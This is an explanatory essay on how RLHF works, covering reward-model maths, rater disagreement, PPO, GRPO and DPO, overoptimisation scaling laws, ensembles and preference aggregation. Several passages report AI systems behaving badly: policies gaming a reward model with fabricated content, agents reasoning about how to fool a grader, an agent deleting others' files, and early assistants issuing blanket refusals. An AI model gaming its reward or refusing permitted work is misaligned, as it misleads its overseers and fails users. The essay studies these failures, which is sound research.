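Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.2. The difference is 1.0, so the model predicts that a rater will choose A with probability 0.73. If the rater does choose A, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the rater chooses B, the loss is −log 0.27, or 1.31. Training then widens the gap between the scores in proportion to 0.27 if the rater chose A, or narrows it in proportion to 0.73 if the rater chose B, so the surprising choice has more influence on the scores.

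If many people rated this pair and 73% of them chose A, the pushes in the two directions would cancel out and the gap would stay at 1.0. The gap therefore reflects how often people prefer one answer to the other, not how much better they think it is. If 99% of raters prefer an answer because the other has a spelling mistake, the gap is 4.6. If 60% prefer an answer because it protects a stranger's privacy, the gap is 0.4, however strongly the 60% feel about it.

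Only differences between scores affect the loss, so scores of 101.2 and 100.2 give the same predictions as 1.2 and 0.2. Because raters compare answers to the same prompt, adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt wouldn't change the loss either. The comparisons therefore don't determine where zero falls, and Ouyang and colleagues had to set it themselves by shifting the scores so that the raters' own demonstrations averaged 0. This was a convenient reference point, but it doesn't separate acceptable from unacceptable conduct.

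In the earlier example, a landlord wants to scare a tenant into leaving. If both sampled letters contain unlawful threats, the rater can only pick the better-written one, and the reward model learns to score it higher. The comparison doesn't record that neither letter should be sent. The lack of a fixed zero does no harm when one of the sampled answers is decent and raters prefer it, because a relative score is enough to favour it. It becomes a problem when all the answers are bad, or when a developer wants to set a minimum acceptable score.

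The model has other weaknesses. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) notes that it was developed for matching players in games, and that it remains unclear why it should suit language models, where each answer is compared with only a few others. The model also combines every quality into a single score. If A scores 1 point higher than B, and B scores 1 point higher than C, the model predicts that 88% of raters will prefer A to C, even if nobody has compared them. If people prefer C to A, perhaps because C is kinder and the earlier choices were based on accuracy, no set of scores can fit all three preferences.

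### How well the scores predicted the raters

InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another on which of two answers was better 72.6% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Raters from a second group, who hadn't taken the screening test, agreed slightly more often, at 77.3%. Careless contractors probably weren't the cause of the disagreement. On an earlier OpenAI project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the researchers agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons, and agreed with the hired raters nearly as often.

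To test the reward model, Ouyang and colleagues divided their raters into five groups, trained on four and predicted the choices of the fifth. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of choices by raters whose comparisons they had trained on, and 69.6% of choices by the others. Disagreement among raters limits how accurate any predictor can be. If raters choose independently and agree 72.6% of the time, a predictor that always picked the more popular answer would be right between 73% and 84% of the time. The limit is 73% if raters split evenly on some pairs and are unanimous on the rest, and 84% if they disagree to the same degree on every pair.

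The small drop for unfamiliar raters suggests that the reward model had learned more than the tastes of particular people. OpenAI's announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), drew this conclusion but cautioned that more work was needed on questions where people disagree. The averages are also weak evidence about moral questions, which made up a tiny share of the prompts.

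A rater may not have a settled view to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, cite sixty years of behavioural research in which people answer questions without holding an opinion, or form one on the spot from cues in the question. In two datasets of human feedback, they found that removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. These raters' errors leaned in one direction, whereas purely random errors would tend to cancel out.

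### What a single comparison leaves out

A customer who has dropped a phone might ask an assistant how to get a refund. In one answer, the assistant suggests admitting the damage and asking about a repair. In the other, it suggests blaming a factory defect. The rater picks the first. She may object to lying, think the lie would fail, or just like the shorter answer. Whatever her reason, the reward model trains on the same data: the prompt, the answer she chose and the answer she rejected.

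The reward model then has to find features that predict choices across the whole dataset. If the honest answers in the data also tend to be shorter, a preference for brevity fits the comparisons as well as a preference for honesty does. The difference would only show up later, on answers that are long and honest or short and dishonest. A varied set of comparisons can separate the two explanations, but someone first has to suspect that honesty and brevity are correlated in the data.

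Raters often give more information than this, and developers then discard much of it. In a recent example, Wang, Zeng and colleagues at the chipmaker NVIDIA released more than 40,000 comparisons with *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025). The table compares it with three earlier projects.

| Project | What raters recorded besides the winner | What the developers did with it |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | A mark from 1 to 7, and labels such as "gives harmful advice" | Left both out of the reward model's loss |
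| Anthropic's assistant (2022) | How strongly they preferred the winner | Dropped the weakest preferences and counted the rest equally |
| Llama 2 (2023) | How strongly they preferred the winner, and whether each answer was safe | Trained for a wider gap in scores when the preference was strong |
| HelpSteer3-Preference (2025) | How strongly they preferred the winner, a short written reason, and an option to reject both answers | Removed every pair that any rater had rejected |

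An option to reject both answers could supply the zero point that comparisons lack, but the NVIDIA team used it only to clean the data. The team also filtered out unsafe prompts and answers beforehand and removed pairs on which raters differed widely. These choices are sensible for a dataset about helpfulness, but a reward model that used only this dataset would be trained on few cases in which conduct was the issue.

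Comparisons also don't record the principle behind a choice. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a study that told 3,603 raters in five countries to follow their own opinions, and contrasts this with the common practice of having raters apply an external rubric. A rubric about conduct would bring RLHF close to explicit value supervision, but the reward model would be trained only on the raters' choices. It may match those choices on familiar cases without having learned the rule that produced them.

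Some researchers now try to recover written criteria from comparisons. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), a model learns to write a grading rubric for each research question. People have compared two reports on each question, and the model earns reward if its rubric gives the higher total to the report they preferred. It also earns reward for correct formatting and for a good score from an AI judge. Developers can read and correct such a rubric, which they can't easily do with a reward model's parameters. However, a rubric can agree with the raters about which report is better for reasons they didn't have.

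### How developers gather comparisons now

The NVIDIA dataset shows how much the work has changed since 2022. More than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions took part, and three to five of them rated each pair. Raters for scientific questions needed a relevant degree, and raters for code needed experience as software engineers. They could search the internet to check facts but could not use language models. Agreement in the final data is very high, at 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect, partly because the team kept only the three most similar ratings for each pair and dropped the pair if even those were far apart.

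Laboratories that want private data usually buy it. According to Lambert, the buyer and a data company first agree on detailed instructions, and the comparisons arrive in weekly batches, typically over about six weeks. A small contract, in his example, costs around $500,000. The first batches are mainly for resolving misunderstandings, and the buyer throws much of that data away. By the fourth or fifth week, the data should be visibly improving the model. Some developers also show their users two answers and ask which is better, though they may use these choices only to evaluate models.

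AI feedback costs a fraction as much as human feedback. Two open datasets from 2023, UltraFeedback and Nectar, used GPT-4 to rate answers. Wang and colleagues object that GPT-4 was less accurate than the best reward models trained on human data, and that it favoured answers resembling its own. The publisher Manning's summary of a chapter on synthetic data says that, as a rule of thumb, human preference data have high noise and low bias, while AI data have low noise and high bias. A judge model repeats the same mistake throughout the dataset, whereas a careless person spoils only a few comparisons. The findings of Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that human data are more biased than this rule implies, at least on questions of harm.

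Models have replaced human raters less completely than they have replaced demonstration writers. According to Lambert, academic studies find that AI preference data perform about as well as human data, yet leading laboratories still treat their human data as a competitive advantage. Many smaller teams use AI feedback or a ready-made reward model instead of human raters. Wang and colleagues noted in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists, although these specialists may also write prompts and difficult tasks. The evidence is firmer for Anthropic, which stated in its Claude 4 documents that it paid people to select preferred outputs.

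Developers are also looking for ways to get more out of the comparisons they already have. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for updating a reward model during reinforcement learning without new human labels. The method estimates the average score for a prompt, treats answers that score well above it as good examples and those well below it as bad ones, and trains the reward model further on both. Average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 76.0% to 77.3%. Because the reward model's own scores determine which answers count as good, the method can sharpen the standard the model started with but can't add one that the original raters never expressed.

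The proportions of human and AI data in the latest models are unknown. Chalkidis found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta described their early projects well, then published much less or nothing about later ones. For GPT-4 and its successors, OpenAI released no details of who the raters were or how it trained them. Of the six model families in the audit, only Anthropic's had any public preference data, about 160,000 comparisons from 2022. Commercial secrecy is one likely reason, but Chalkidis also suggests that developers have turned to reasoning and agents, and that their human feedback methods may not have changed enough to report.

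As of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model whose developers have released all of its human preference data and the methods used to collect them. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) calls on developers to publish each rater's choices instead of a single combined label, so that others can study where raters disagreed. Without at least the instructions and a sample of the comparisons, outsiders can't tell whether the raters behind a current model ever judged an agent's conduct, or what they were told to look for.

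## Optimising the model against the learned reward

In the second half of RLHF, the policy trains against the reward model on a new set of prompts. InstructGPT's developers used about 31,000 prompts at this stage, and no person rated the answers. Using the reward model in place of human raters makes the method affordable, but training then reinforces the reward model's errors along with its accurate scores.

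### The objective and its solution

If developers trained for the score alone, the policy could drift towards whatever odd text the reward model happens to overrate. They therefore subtract a KL penalty, and look for the policy π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here π₀ is the starting model, usually the one trained on demonstrations, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) over outputs sampled from the new policy π. It is zero if the two models give every output the same probability, and it grows as π gives more probability to outputs that were unlikely under π₀. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

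This problem has an exact solution, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives as

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x).

Each output's old probability is multiplied by exp(reward/β), and Z(x) rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose there are only three possible answers to the customer who dropped a phone and wants a refund. The first is a vague apology, the second suggests admitting the damage and asking about a repair, and the third cites a consumer law that guarantees a refund. The starting model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2. At β = 1, the multipliers are 1, 2.72 and 7.39, and after rescaling the probabilities become 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. At β = 0.25, the multipliers are 1, 55 and 2,981, and the third answer's probability rises to 0.97.

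Suppose the law cited in the third answer doesn't exist. The reward model scored that answer highly because answers that cited a law usually won their comparisons. The answer's true worth is 0, the same as the vague apology's.

| Penalty | Vague apology | Honest advice | Invented law | Average score from the reward model | Average true worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
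| β = 2 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 1.03 | 0.32 |
| β = 1 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 1.35 | 0.29 |
| β = 0.25 | under 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 1.97 | 0.03 |

The reward model's score rises all the way down the table. True worth rises slightly at first, because light training mostly moves probability away from the vague apology, and then collapses as most of the probability shifts to the invented law.

Comparisons don't fix a zero point for the scores, but this kind of training doesn't need one. Adding the same constant to every score for a prompt multiplies every output's weight by the same factor, which cancels when the weights are rescaled into probabilities.

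### How PPO and GRPO approach the solution

Nobody can compute this solution directly for a language model, because Z(x) is a sum over every text the model could write. Training instead approaches it in small steps. InstructGPT's developers used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a general reinforcement learning algorithm that OpenAI researchers published in 2017.

In each training step, the policy writes answers to a batch of prompts. The reward model scores each finished answer, and the program subtracts the KL penalty, which it calculates token by token from the probabilities under the policy and the starting model. Another network, the value function, estimates at each token how much reward is still to come. The advantage of a token is roughly the reward that followed minus this estimate, so a positive advantage means the answer turned out better than expected from that point. Ouyang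 and colleagues initialised their value function with the reward model's parameters.

The program then raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the others, within limits. Let ρ be a token's new probability divided by its probability when the policy wrote the answer, and A its advantage. PPO maximises the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A),

where clip replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest end of it. Suppose ε is 0.2 and a token with a positive advantage had a probability of 0.10. Raising it to 0.12 improves the objective, but raising it further gains nothing. As *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) explains, this removes the incentive for very large changes. Taking the smaller of the two terms matters when an update has gone the wrong way. If the good token's probability has dropped to 0.05, the unclipped term is the smaller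 one, so the objective still pushes the probability back up. After a few updates, the policy writes new answers and the cycle repeats.

Clipping and the KL penalty both limit how much the policy changes, but clipping compares it with the version that generated the latest batch, while the KL penalty compares it with the starting model. Hundreds of small steps can therefore add up to a large change despite clipping. Some developers have made the KL penalty very weak. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes Anthropic's first large RLHF project, in which β was 0.001. The divergence typically stayed below 100 nats, so the penalty reduced the reward by less than 0.1 points, and the researchers suspected it was unnecessary.

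The value function takes up a lot of memory, because it is often as large as the policy. GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), does away with it. The policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage is

(its score − the group's average score) / the standard deviation of the group's scores.

In GRPO, four answers to the same prompt with scores of 2, 1, 1 and 0 get advantages of about 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. According to Lambert, GRPO usually needs many more answers per prompt than PPO, because an answer's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the others in its group. GRPO also normally includes the KL penalty in the loss instead of subtracting it from the reward.

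GRPO is best known for training on checkable problems, but it also works with learned rewards. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) credits it with bringing a general-purpose model closer to human preferences. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, reward-model scores of 1.02, 1.01, 1.01 and 1.00 produce the same advantages as 2, 1, 1 and 0, so a negligible difference changes the policy as much as a clear one. When the answers are nearly equal, small errors in the reward model can determine which one training favours.

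### Training on comparisons without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same objective by another route. It starts by taking logarithms of the solution above and rearranging it to give the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

A trained policy's probabilities therefore imply a reward for every output, apart from the term with Z(x), which nobody can calculate. But that term is the same for two answers to the same prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between their rewards. The term cancels, leaving

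P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(β log(π(A) / π₀(A)) − β log(π(B) / π₀(B))),

where both probabilities are for answers to the same prompt. Developers put this probability into the loss they would use for a reward model, but adjust the policy itself. Each comparison raises the chosen answer's probability relative to the starting model and lowers the rejected one's.

The refund example can serve as a check. At β = 1, the probability of the invented law rose from 0.20 to 0.53, a log ratio of 0.97, and the probability of the honest advice fell from 0.30 to 0.29, a log ratio of −0.03. The log ratios differ by 1, which equals the difference between the two scores, 2 and 1.

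*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) reports that DPO matched or beat PPO-based RLHF with almost no tuning. DPO also doesn't require running a reward model or generating answers during training, which makes preference training practical for small teams. In its basic form, however, it trains on a fixed collection of answers, so if the policy develops a new behaviour during training, none of the comparisons will contain it. With PPO, the reward model at least scores the policy's current answers.

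For supervising values, the choice between ordinary RLHF and DPO matters less than the comparisons both train on. If raters preferred answers containing invented laws, either method would train the policy to invent laws. Training too hard is also still a danger without a reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that DPO and related methods degrade at large KL divergences much as ordinary RLHF does.

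### What the method achieved in 2022

InstructGPT established RLHF as a way to build assistants. Raters preferred answers from its smallest version, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those from the original GPT-3, with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, raters chose InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time, or 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included well-chosen examples. The test prompts came from customers whose data was not used in training. Most of these customers had been writing for earlier InstructGPT models, which put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, but the results barely changed on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3.

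InstructGPT also made up information less often than GPT-3 in tasks where the answer should rely only on a supplied text, such as summarising (21% of the time, compared with 41%). When told to be respectful, it produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. It was not significantly better on two tests of social bias. Raters may have influenced fabrication more than bias because they can check a summary against its source, while bias often shows only across many answers.

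Training against the reward model also made InstructGPT worse at some standard language tests, including reading comprehension and translation. Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of the loss by mixing ordinary pretraining updates into the reinforcement learning, and raters did not like the answers any less.

Anthropic's assistant is a more direct test of whether comparisons can teach a model to avoid harm, because its developers collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. RLHF improved the larger models, which had up to 52 billion parameters, on almost all standard language tests, but made the smaller ones worse. In one comparison, raters preferred the assistant's answers to those of professional writers about 57% of the time, though Bai and colleagues advise caution about this result.

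People found it much easier to provoke harmful answers from models trained only on helpfulness comparisons than from models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. A reward model trained on one kind also did much worse than chance on the other. The helpfulness comparisons worked against harmlessness here because a rater who wants the most helpful answer will favour one that complies with a harmful request. The developers got a more harmless assistant because they deliberately collected comparisons about harm. RLHF can therefore provide some supervision of a model's values, but only if its data include situations in which good conduct and helpfulness diverge.

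### When a better score means a worse answer

Early in the same project, harmlessness training went too far, and many of Anthropic's models gave the same exaggerated response to any remotely sensitive question, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. This is overoptimisation, in which training raises the reward model's score so far that true quality falls.

Bai and colleagues traced the problem to their data. Raters in the harm task had picked the worse answer, so their choices taught the reward model what to avoid but seldom what a good reply to a harmful request would look like. The researchers wanted a model that acted as a "hostage negotiator", explaining why a request was harmful and trying to talk the person out of it, but a flat refusal scored well enough and was easier to learn. By then, the policy's harmlessness scores were at the upper end of the range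 in the comparison data, where the reward model had little data to learn from. Using more helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem.

To see when a reward model stops being reliable, the team split its comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They optimised policies against the first model and scored them with the second. The two models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the first model's scores rose increasingly above the second's. Since both models learned from the same group of raters, this test can't detect errors the models share. Asking people to rate the policy throughout training would be better, but collecting enough ratings is expensive.

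Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the cost of human labels by treating the scores of InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 comparisons, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred, and trained smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the labels. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and tracked the gold score, which was not used to train the policies.

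They optimised the model using PPO with the KL penalty switched off, and separately using best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and the program keeps the one with the highest score. Best-of-n sampling changes no parameters, but it shifts the probabilities of the answers that users receive. The KL divergence from the model's original distribution is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 nats for n = 1,000.

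In both cases, the gold score rose and then fell while the small model's score mostly kept rising. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b for constants fitted to the data, the gold score followed

d × (a − b × d) for best-of-n, and d × (a − b × log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constant a describes the early gain, and b describes how fast the reward model's errors reduce it. For best-of-n, the peak is at d = a/(2b), and at twice that distance the policy is no better than when it started. The researchers chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, then tested it up to 60,000, and it still fit.

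Larger reward models had a smaller b, so policies trained against them reached a higher peak and declined more slowly. Training the reward models on more comparisons also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 they did little better than chance. Policy size mattered surprisingly little. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started better, but both peaked at almost the same divergence.

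Gao and colleagues suggest two mechanisms. First, a reward model's scores contain some noise, so choosing the highest-scoring answer partly selects for errors in its favour. Under simple assumptions, this makes the gains smaller than the scores indicate but doesn't reverse them. They attribute the reversal mainly to the second mechanism, in which the policy moves outside the range of answers on which the reward model was trained. For example, if longer answers usually won in the comparisons, the reward model may keep rewarding length well after it stops helping. They had seen InstructGPT-type models produce very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

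Their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model on purpose, and they warned that the curves might break down for models that could. That warning had become relevant by July 2026, when OpenAI's agents reasoned at length about how to fool a grader. The experiment also treats the gold model's labels as correct by definition, so the curves leave out a second gap that real projects have, between what raters choose and what people want.

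### Larger reward models, ensembles and fresh data

Later researchers kept the gold-model design and tested ways to postpone the decline. Larger reward models still help, but *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) points out that scaling up isn't always feasible, because each larger reward model has to be built on another large pretrained model.

Gathering more comparisons has steeply diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score that a policy reached before declining grew roughly in line with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. On that curve, matching the gain from increasing 600 comparisons to 300,000 would require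 increasing 300,000 to about 1.2 billion. A plain logarithm fits the results for the smallest reward model nearly as well, and would put the figure at 150 million.

They also proved an upper limit in a simplified setting. If true quality varies between answers with standard deviation σ, a policy can gain at most

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

where K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, and picking the best of N random draws from a bell curve gains only about σ√(2 log N), so the data can't support a larger gain. The proof treats the answers' qualities as independent, which leaves out a reward model's ability to generalise from one answer to similar ones. The experiments with real reward models followed a similar curve anyway. For a developer, the result implies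 that the divergence a policy can safely use grows only with the logarithm of the data.

An ensemble combines several reward models, in the hope that an answer which fools one won't fool the rest. This works to the extent that their errors differ. If the errors of J equally accurate models have an average correlation of ρ, the ensemble is worth

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent models. With a correlation of 0.5, five models are worth 1.7 and no number of them is worth more than 2. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, found that four real reward models were worth only about 1.5.

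They then used five models to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. Averaging the five models' scores reduced inflated scores considerably compared with using a single model, but raised the share of correct choices by only 2.8 percentage points. None of the more sophisticated ways of combining the scores clearly picked better answers than averaging. Room for improvement was limited because the small model that generated the answers was right only 3% of the time, and most problems had no correct answer among the 32.

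Afrin and Shihab also prove that an error shared by every model in an ensemble can't be detected from their scores. If every model overrates an answer by one point, the scores are the same as if the answer really were one point better, and the error causes no disagreement between the models. Detecting it takes outside evidence, such as a known correct answer, which is available for mathematics problems but usually not for questions about how to treat a stranger.

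Refreshing the data addresses the cause that Gao and colleagues emphasised, which is that the policy comes to produce answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. People compare answers from the latest policy, and developers use the comparisons to retrain the reward model and then train the policy again. Anthropic did this about once a week in 2022. When Bai and colleagues trained two policies on equal amounts of helpfulness data, raters preferred the one whose data included comparisons from these later rounds. The final reward model predicted people's choices correctly in 74% of comparisons between early answers but only 67% of comparisons between answers from the retrained policies, presumably because good answers are harder to tell apart.

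Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied four rounds of iterated RLHF with small models and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. After one round, policies that moved more than about 200 nats from the starting model fell below their original quality, but after four rounds they stayed above it. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained with every method the researchers tried.

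The details of the procedure made a large difference. Training each new reward model on all the comparisons collected so far worked best. Averaging the reward models from different rounds was not clearly better than using the latest one, although these ensembles came closer to the best method when the models in them were larger. Restarting the policy from the original model in every round was safest, because policies that continued from the previous round had trouble recovering once they had overoptimised, even with a better reward model.

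These methods have made overoptimisation more manageable since 2022, but each only brings the reward model closer to the labels it learns from. Success against a gold model is therefore weak evidence that they would help a project whose raters were wrong or never saw the conduct that mattered. New comparisons could help with unseen conduct if developers show raters what the policy has started to do.

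### Why the KL penalty can't correct a wrong standard

Developers added the KL penalty partly to prevent overoptimisation, but Gao and colleagues found that it worked much like stopping training early. Policies trained with a stronger penalty ended up closer to the starting model, but at any given divergence from that model they had the same gold score as policies trained without a penalty. The researchers cautioned that this result could depend on their training settings.

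The refund example shows why a penalty helps so little when the scores are wrong. The invented law scores highest, so the policy will favour it at any finite β. Only an infinitely strong penalty would remove the error's influence, and that would also prevent all learning. The best setting, β of about 2.2, gives an average true worth of 0.32. If the reward model had correctly scored the invented law at 0, the same training would have reached 0.54 at β = 1 and 0.96 at β = 0.25. A developer who sees only the reward model's scores can't find the best setting, because the average score keeps improving as the penalty weakens.

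KL divergence also measures how much probabilities change, regardless of what the change means. Suppose that an agent deletes other people's files in 1% of its runs, and training raises this to 10%. If nothing else changes, the divergence is only 0.14 nats, much smaller than the distances in the experiments above. At the strength Anthropic used in 2022, the penalty would be about 0.0001 points of reward. A harmless change of tone that affects every sentence could incur a far larger penalty.

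Staying close to the starting model has some value of its own, because that model has learned many habits worth keeping from human writing and demonstrations, including ones that no rater thought to reward. But the penalty preserves its bad habits just as strongly. Suppose that 99 in 100 of the starting model's letters for the landlord contain unlawful threats, and that the reward model correctly scores a lawful letter 2 points higher. After training at β = 1, only about 7% of the letters would be lawful, compared with about 97% at β = 0.25. A weaker penalty lets training follow the reward model more closely, whether or not its scores are right.

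## Which values the comparisons contain, and whose

A reward model's standard comes from many people's choices, and nobody writes it down. To identify it, researchers have examined the comparisons and the scores of reward models trained on them. They have mostly used the comparisons Anthropic released in 2022, because leading developers have published little other comparison data.

### What the comparisons are about

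In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) set out to identify the human values in preference data. They searched nine journals in ethics and related fields for papers on human values and grouped the values they found into seven categories. Five annotators then assigned 6,501 examples from the Anthropic data to these categories.

Two categories, seeking practical information and acquiring knowledge for its own sake, made up 68% of the examples. Duty and accountability made up 9.5%, and justice and the rights of people and animals made up 3.1%. The team trained a classifier on these labels and ran it on the full Anthropic data and two other training sets. Justice and rights accounted for 1.76% of the Anthropic texts, 0.17% of a set of GPT-4's answers to instructions, and 0.04% of texts from WebGPT, an OpenAI project on answering questions with web searches.

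These figures reflect the subjects of the conversations more than what raters value. The annotators put a question about the largest branch of the US military under wisdom and knowledge, but a rater choosing between two answers may have cared about accuracy, brevity or anything else. The low share for justice means that few conversations raised a question of justice, so a reward model would have about 3,000 such pairs to learn from, out of 169,000.

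The audit also cannot show which values make a text more likely to be preferred. The classifier found justice and rights in 1.76% of both the preferred and the rejected texts, and the rates for the two largest categories were almost as close. But the two texts in a pair differ only in the assistant's last reply, and the classifier processed at most 128 tokens of each, so it may often have processed the same words for both.

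The annotators also found preferred answers that were plainly bad. In one case, a user asks how to make society less beneficial to women, and the assistant suggests redefining the word "woman". The rater may have chosen this answer only because the other one seemed worse, without approving of it.

### What a reward model picks up

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) examined the scores instead, comparing two versions of a reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source project. The first had trained on comparisons of summaries, web answers and replies to instructions, and the second had also trained on the Anthropic data. GPT-4 Turbo marked each text in the data for 19 features. The data were meant to teach two of these, helpfulness and harmlessness, and the other 17 included eloquence and a positive tone. A regression then estimated how many points each feature added to the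 score when the prompt and the other features stayed the same.

Before training on the Anthropic data, the reward model scored a harmless text 0.85 points lower than a harmful one. Afterwards it scored the harmless text 2.09 points higher, on a scale that ran from about −8.5 to 6.2. The bonus for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. This is good evidence that comparisons can train a reward model to favour harmlessness, at least by GPT-4 Turbo's labels. Some of those labels changed when the researchers used a different language model to assign them.

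The second version scored the human-preferred text higher in 74% of pairs, up from 57%. Revel and colleagues call the remaining 26% "alignment resistance", which suggests that the reward model rejects certain values, but a simpler explanation is that many of the human choices were close to arbitrary. In 73% of pairs, GPT-4 Turbo found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness between the two texts. Where it did find one, it agreed with the human choice in 86% of the pairs that both versions of the reward model got right, but in only 34% of those that both got wrong.

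The reward model was somewhat sensitive to style. The researchers had a language model reword a 1% sample of the texts while keeping their meaning, and the reward model's agreement with the human choices fell by three points. Of the features they tested, only tone had a statistically significant effect. When rewording made the preferred text less positive, the odds that the reward model would switch to favoring the other text rose by 13%. The effect is small, but a policy trained with this reward model could gain some reward by sounding more positive.

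### How many people's choices become one score

Both audits treat the raters as one person. When raters disagree, fitting a reward model also determines how much each rater's view counts.

Suppose a hundred raters compare answers A and B. Sixty mildly prefer A, which is worth 1 point more to each of them than B. A would badly harm the other forty, and is worth 3 points less to each of them. If everyone picks the answer that is better for them, A wins 60% of the comparisons. The Bradley-Terry model, which converts choice rates into score differences, then scores A higher by ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. But A leaves the group 60 points worse off than B does, because the sixty gain 60 points and the forty lose 120. The score difference would still be 0.41 if each of the forty lost 30 points instead of 3.

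*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a more realistic case, in which a company trains a college admissions chatbot on its customers' feedback. Most customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This saves most users a little time but deprives some low-income students of information they need to afford college. The reward model can't account for this difference because its input includes the question and the answers but not the customer's income. The paper calls such missing information hidden context. It can also be the rater's identity, instructions or mood.

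With unlimited data and complete freedom in assigning scores, the fitted scores provably rank answers by their Borda count. This voting rule ranks each candidate by how often voters prefer it to a randomly drawn rival. It tends to favour answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate.

The result can depend on which other answers are in the data. Suppose 60% of raters like answer A best and the other 40% like it least, and 75% prefer B to C. A wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the other two. B wins 40% against A and 75% against C, for an average of 57.5%, so A ranks first. Now suppose the policy also generates a paraphrase of C. A's average stays at 60%, but B's rises to 63.3% because B also wins 75% of its comparisons with the paraphrase. B now ranks first, even though the raters' preferences are the same.

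Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that language models produce many such near-copies. One remedy is to give less weight to answers that resemble many others, but developers then have to decide which answers count as similar. The survey also describes a problem that arises because a real reward model uses the same parameters to produce every score, so it can't set each one freely. In simplified reward models with this constraint, the answer that every rater preferred can get the lower score.

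Siththaranjan and colleagues also found that when people's disagreement follows the same pattern for every answer, the scores correctly rank answers by their average value to people. Minor differences of taste may fit this condition. The method fails when disagreement is concentrated on particular answers, as with the Pell Grant, and moral disagreements are often like this. The researchers proved that no algorithm can always recover the average from comparisons alone, however many it has.

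Giving strong feelings more weight could let a small group with extreme views control the outcome. Borda count offers some protection against this, but it also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences, for instance by voting against a good answer that competes with their favourite.

### How much the missing intensity can cost

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measured the loss by distortion, which is the best average value that any policy could give users divided by the average value that the trained policy gives them. A distortion of 2 means that users get, on average, half the value that the best policy would give them.

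The standard way of training a reward model assumes that people choose somewhat at random, picking A over B with probability sigmoid(s × (value of A − value of B)), where s is how sharply choices follow values. The randomness helps because people who always choose consistently reveal nothing about how much they care. In the example with a hundred raters, at s = 1 the sixty with a mild preference choose A only 73% of the time, while the forty who would be harmed choose B 95% of the time. A then wins 46% of the comparisons, and the reward model correctly ranks B higher. At s = 2, A wins 53% and the model again wrongly ranks A higher.

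If each answer is worth between 0 and 1 to each person, and each person makes only one comparison, every possible method has a worst-case distortion of at least

(s / 2) × (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s)).

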